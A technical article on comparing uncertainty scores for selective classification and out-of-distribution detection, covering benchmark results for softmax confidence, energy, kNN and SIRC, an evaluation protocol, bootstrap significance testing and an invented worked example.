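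A summary of ranking quality can also hide the fact that no score could reach the target accuracy. If a model is right on a share p of cases and keeps a share c, its accuracy on the kept cases cannot exceed p/c. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to language models that diagnose rare diseases. Eight small models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so even an ideal score that kept only a tenth of the cases would be right on at most 46% of them. At 4.6% overall accuracy, AUGRC can range only from 0.477 for a random score to 0.455 for an ideal one. PRR would still range from 0 to 1, so it could make a good ranking of almost entirely wrong answers look like a success.

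## Comparing methods fairly

Which method ranks first depends on which inputs the scores are meant to separate. An OOD detector should separate OOD inputs from all ID inputs, including those the network gets wrong. A system that acts on the network's answers should separate correct answers from everything else, because a wrong answer does harm whether the input is ID or OOD. Misclassified ID inputs are therefore grouped with correctly classified ones in the first task and with OOD inputs in the second, so a change that helps with one task can hurt the other.

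### Better detection, worse filtering

If acc is the network's accuracy on ID inputs, then

detection AUC = acc × (AUC for OOD inputs against right ID answers) + (1 − acc) × (AUC for OOD inputs against wrong ID answers).

Suppose a network is right on 80% of ID inputs, and two uncertainty scores both have an AUC of 0.92 for separating OOD inputs from the ID inputs it gets right. The first score gives ID mistakes almost as much uncertainty as OOD inputs, so its AUC for separating the two is only 0.55. The second gives the mistakes less uncertainty, which raises that AUC to 0.69. The scores' AUCs for separating OOD inputs from all ID inputs are then 0.846 and 0.874. The second is higher only because that score gives less uncertainty to the network's mistakes.

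Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, found that energy does this. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes with five random seeds and tested it on ten OOD datasets, which ranged from closely related ImageNet classes to satellite images and random noise. The network misclassified 19% of the ID test images. Each AUC in the table measures how well a score separates correctly classified ID images from a group that the system should set aside.

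| Score | ID mistakes | OOD, average of ten datasets | Related ImageNet classes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.856 | 0.929 |
| Entropy | 0.901 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.938 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.927 | 0.820 | 0.954 |
| kNN | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.683 | 0.981 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.929 | 0.789 | 0.985 |
| SIRC (entropy and leftover features) | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.967 |

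Energy has an AUC 0.012 higher than softmax confidence on OOD inputs but 0.083 lower on ID mistakes, so the better method depends on how many of each the system receives. With the two AUCs weighted by those numbers, energy is better only when OOD inputs make up more than 87% of the inputs the system should set aside. At a 19% error rate on ID inputs, about 57% of all incoming inputs would have to be OOD.

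Xia and Bouganis also varied the OOD share and the relative weight of the two kinds of error. Softmax confidence was best when ID mistakes dominated. Energy and ViM could do much better when far-OOD inputs were common, but on the nearer datasets they did worse than softmax confidence at every OOD share.

Li, Lu and colleagues criticise softmax scores for not distinguishing uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity with the input. This matters much less here, because the system should often set aside in-distribution inputs with uncertain labels anyway.

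### Adding feature information to softmax

SIRC, the last row of the table, is Xia and Bouganis's own method (softmax information retaining combination). It raises the softmax score only when the features look unusual. Written as an uncertainty score, it is

(1 − p₁) × [1 + exp(−(f − a)/σ)].

Here f is a feature-based score that is higher for familiar inputs, such as the negated kNN distance, and σ is the standard deviation of f on ID data. a is 3σ below the average of f on ID data. The version in the table uses entropy instead of 1 − p₁, and its f measures the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

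The bracket is about 1.05 for an input with average features, 2 for one three standard deviations below average, and 21 for one six below. An image with a softmax confidence of 0.95 and average features scores about 0.05. One with a confidence of 0.99 but features six standard deviations below average scores 0.21, which marks it as more suspicious despite its higher confidence. Most ID inputs have a bracket close to 1 and keep their softmax ranking, so SIRC detects ID mistakes almost as well as softmax confidence does.

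SIRC cannot improve detection where its feature score adds no useful information, and on the related ImageNet classes it did no better than entropy alone. Using three feature scores at once made the gains more consistent across datasets but slightly worsened the ranking of mistakes on in-distribution inputs.

### Mistakes under covariate shift

The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, which Traub and colleagues later reused, covers a much wider range of shifts. Its images include tissue slides and wildlife photographs, and it tests networks on ordinary ID images, unseen subtypes of known classes, 15 kinds of artificial corruption and new classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested output-based scores, Monte Carlo dropout, the Mahalanobis distance and three methods that learn a confidence value during training.

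No method consistently beat softmax confidence. Either plain softmax confidence or its average over dropout runs was best or close to best on every in-distribution test and every covariate shift. The table gives AURC (lower is better) for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
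| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD detectors are useful mainly for far-OOD inputs. The results in this table don't fit that conclusion neatly, since Mahalanobis beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, which is near-OOD, and lost to it on house numbers, which are far-OOD. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID inputs that the network misclassified, to keep the focus on the new classes. Those three rows therefore don't show how well a score performs when mistakes and new classes occur together.

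Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the same procedure to compare more scores on small convolutional networks trained from scratch and vision transformers pretrained on a larger dataset. Scores computed from softmax probabilities were best at finding ID mistakes on both kinds of network. Other families of scores did better only when the test inputs came from new classes.

They explain the other winners' results by how training arranges the features. In some networks, the features of each class shrink towards a single point that lines up with that class's final-layer weights, an effect called neural collapse. The convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet came close to this state, and scores that compare an input with typical members of each class did well on it. The transformers were further from it, and those scores lost their advantage. This explanation is plausible, but the networks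 differed in both design and pretraining, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

### Margins on mixed data

Liang, Peng and Sun included all three kinds of error in one test. They tested EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy, on a pool of 50,000 ID images, 950,000 corrupted images and 17,256 photographs of new classes. The table again gives AURC.

| Score | ID only | ID and corrupted | ID and new classes | All three |
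|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional margin | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.054 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.066 |
| SIRC | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.137 | 0.065 |
| kNN | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| Energy | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.181 | 0.118 |

The margin's lead is largest among the most certain inputs. When in-distribution images and images from new classes were pooled, its error averaged 1.0% over retention fractions up to 10%, compared with 13.1% for softmax confidence. Rounding high confidences to exactly 1 could produce such a gap, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the maximum logit does not saturate and had an even higher average error of 21.1%.

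Liang, Peng and Sun's example with four overlapping clusters of points suggests why the geometric margin outperformed softmax confidence at high retention fractions. The margin set aside points close to any boundary between classes, whereas softmax confidence mainly set aside points near the centre, where all four classes meet. A reasonably good classifier tends to make its mistakes along the boundaries. When they scattered the points so widely that the classes mixed, the margin lost its lead at high retention fractions.

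The ImageNet result does not hold on every dataset. On wildlife photographs that included new camera locations, the functional margin and softmax confidence had AURCs of 0.100 and 0.101. On product reviews that included new reviewers, their AURCs were 0.142 and 0.140. The "all three" column is mostly a test of corruption, since new classes make up under 2% of its images. The kNN score measured distance between logits, using a small sample of ID images, so its results are little evidence about distance in feature space.

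### Comparisons from 2026

Li, Sha and colleagues pooled ID and OOD images on the OpenOOD benchmark and counted misclassified ID images and accepted OOD images as errors. The table lists AURCs, which can be compared only within a column because the OOD datasets differ in size.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
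| Energy | 0.206 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| kNN | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| SIRC (softmax and feature length) | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.102 |

Softmax confidence performed well on near-OOD data and on ImageNet, but energy and kNN outperformed it on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. SIRC did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 but slightly worse on ImageNet, where the network was a transformer. SIRC is reputed never to do worse than softmax, but Xia and Bouganis developed it on convolutional networks, so this may not hold for transformers.

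Changing the training lowered the near-OOD AURC more than changing the score did. With the CIFAR-100 network fixed, Li, Sha and colleagues lowered it from 0.202 to 0.196 by adding the best second score they tried to softmax confidence. Their improved training recipe lowered it to 0.173 with softmax confidence alone. Introducing a new score and a new network together can therefore make it easy to attribute the network's gain to the score.

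*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines softmax confidence with a distance. Its method, CANARY, removes the 512 main directions of variation from the features and measures how far the rest lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts the confidence and the distance to percentiles and combines them with a weight tuned only on ID data. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 pairings of a network with a shifted version of ImageNet. The pairings use only five networks, so they are far from independent. They all test covariate shift, so this is evidence about finding mistakes, not about detecting new classes.

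The gains were largest where softmax confidence was weak. On two transformers of the same design, the gains were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUC. Shin and Kim also found that how well a score performs alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to another score. Measuring distance only to training images in the predicted class, instead of to all training images, improved the distance score by 5.6 points on its own, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence.

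Combining scores can also make failure prediction worse. *ShiftGuard* fitted a logistic regression to predict mistakes on CIFAR-10 from softmax confidence, entropy and distance to the predicted class's average features. The failure AUC was 0.923 for softmax confidence, 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for all three together. Logistic regression gives distance the same weight for every input, whereas SIRC gives it little weight until the features look unusual. The test used one training run, a deliberately simple distance and no OOD images, so it shows the risk of combining scores carelessly more than it shows how useful distance is.

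### A protocol

These steps can guide a new comparison or help a reader judge a published one.

1. State what the score should separate, the expected share of OOD inputs, and the relative cost of accepting an OOD input and an ID mistake. If nobody knows the OOD share, test several, such as 1%, 10% and 50%.
2. Use the same trained network for every score. If a method changes the network, present the result as a comparison of whole systems.
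3. Give each input one job: training the network, fitting the score, choosing the threshold or final testing.
4. Before drawing any curve, report accuracy with all inputs kept and the detection AUC for each OOD dataset. Add the failure AUC on ID inputs if mistakes matter.
5. Plot accuracy or generalised risk against the retention fraction, with lines for random and ideal scores. At several points, list how many inputs of each class remain and what share of them is OOD.
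6. Compare methods at the retention fraction the system will use, and then on the common subset, meaning the inputs that both methods keep.
7. Repeat the test with several OOD datasets and several training seeds, and publish the separate results as well as the average.
8. Give an interval for each difference between methods, and correct for the number of comparisons.
9. Disclose every setting that shifted or OOD data helped to choose.

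The second step protects against a misleading failure AUC. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether an answer is right, originally beat Monte Carlo dropout on this measure. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result but found that dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, so the two methods were scored on different sets of mistakes, and dropout's set was smaller. On CIFAR-100, dropout had the better AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet.

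Even when methods are compared on the same network, low numerical precision can make the baseline look worse than it is. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that computing softmax in the usual 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding on 82% of the images. The failure AUC of softmax confidence was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. This difference is larger than most improvements reported for new scores.

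*ShiftGuard* illustrates the third step. It used 45,000 images to train the network, 2,000 to choose the best training epoch, 1,000 to compute the class averages, 1,000 to fit the combined scores and 1,000 to set thresholds. It did not use the 10,000 test images until the end.

The last step matters because tuning on OOD data is common and often legitimate. Li, Sha and colleagues chose each score's settings with both ID and OOD validation images, and said so openly. Their results therefore apply to someone who already has examples of OOD inputs. They also tested the effect of having the wrong kind of examples. They chose two thresholds, one for softmax confidence and one for an OOD score, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then switched the OOD data to handwritten digits. The F1 score was 0.260, compared with 0.319 when the thresholds were chosen on the digits. The pair still beat either score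 used alone with a transferred threshold, but by at most 0.016.

Their summary measure for pairs of scores hides this difficulty. At each retention level, it uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

### Testing whether a difference is real

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two methods:

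1. Draw a new test set of the original size from the test inputs, with replacement, keeping the numbers of ID and OOD inputs fixed.
2. Compute the result for both methods on this same draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Using the same draw for both methods matters because a draw with many hard images worsens both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared effect. The two methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for their paired difference clearly excludes zero.

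This interval accounts for variation in the choice of test images, but not for random variation between training runs. With several training runs, the researcher can resample the runs as well as the images. *ShiftGuard* has only one run, so resampling can't show whether a second network would rank the methods in the same order.

Testing many pairs of methods produces false discoveries. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so even if all the methods were equally good, about four differences would be significant at the 5% level. The Holm correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, then comparing the first with 0.05/78, the second with 0.05/77 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

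Traub and colleagues used this correction when they compared rankings under AURC and AUGRC. They averaged results over training runs and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each pair of methods across their bootstrap samples. But researchers can draw as many bootstrap samples as they like, and with enough of them even a trivial difference will be significant under this test. The paired bootstrap interval avoids this problem because drawing more samples makes its endpoints more precise but doesn't narrow it. Traub and colleagues advise against picking a single winner from ranks alone.

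Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores within each combination of dataset, training method and measure, then tested whether the average ranks differed. After a Holm correction, they reported groups of scores whose ranks did not differ significantly from the best. This is more honest than naming one winner when the gaps are small. However, they counted AURC and AUGRC as separate combinations, although both are calculated from the same predictions, which overstates the amount of evidence. Ranks also don't show how far ahead the best score was.

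### One comparison worked through

In this invented example, a test set has 9,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs from new classes. The same network classifies the inputs for both methods and is right on 90% of the ID inputs. Method A scores uncertainty by distance to the training data, and method B scores it by softmax confidence. Each method sets aside the 2,000 inputs with the highest uncertainty scores.

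| | All inputs | Kept by A | Kept by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ID answers | 8,100 | 7,200 | 7,350 |
| Wrong ID answers | 900 | 700 | 250 |
| OOD inputs | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Error share | 19.0% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| OOD share | 10.0% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Detection AUC, all inputs | | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Failure AUC, ID inputs | | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Method A detects out-of-distribution inputs much better than method B, but B leaves fewer errors at 80% retention because it removes 650 of the 900 in-distribution mistakes, while A removes only 200.

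Suppose 6,800 of the inputs that A keeps are also kept by B, and the network gets 300 of them wrong. These errors count equally against both methods, so the methods differ only in the other 1,200 inputs that each keeps. The network makes 500 errors on A's 1,200 and 350 on B's. An approximate 95% interval for the gap in error share is 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points, so B's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test inputs. With a tenth as many inputs in the same proportions, the interval would be −0.4 to 4.1 points. Because that range includes zero, the test could not show which method has the lower error share.

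Method B suits a clinic that refers one patient in five and acts on the network's answers for the rest, provided its patients resemble this mixture. Method A suits a team looking for new classes to label and add to the training data, since it finds 900 of the 1,000 OOD inputs while B finds only 600. A would also be the better choice if a separate check already caught most ID mistakes.

The clinic's choice could change with the proportion of OOD inputs or the relative harm of each kind of error. With both thresholds unchanged, A would let through fewer errors than B once OOD inputs exceeded about 14% of the total. At the original 10%, A would cause less harm if accepting an OOD input were more than 1.5 times as harmful as accepting an ID mistake. A combination such as SIRC might beat both, but the clinic would have to test it in the same way.
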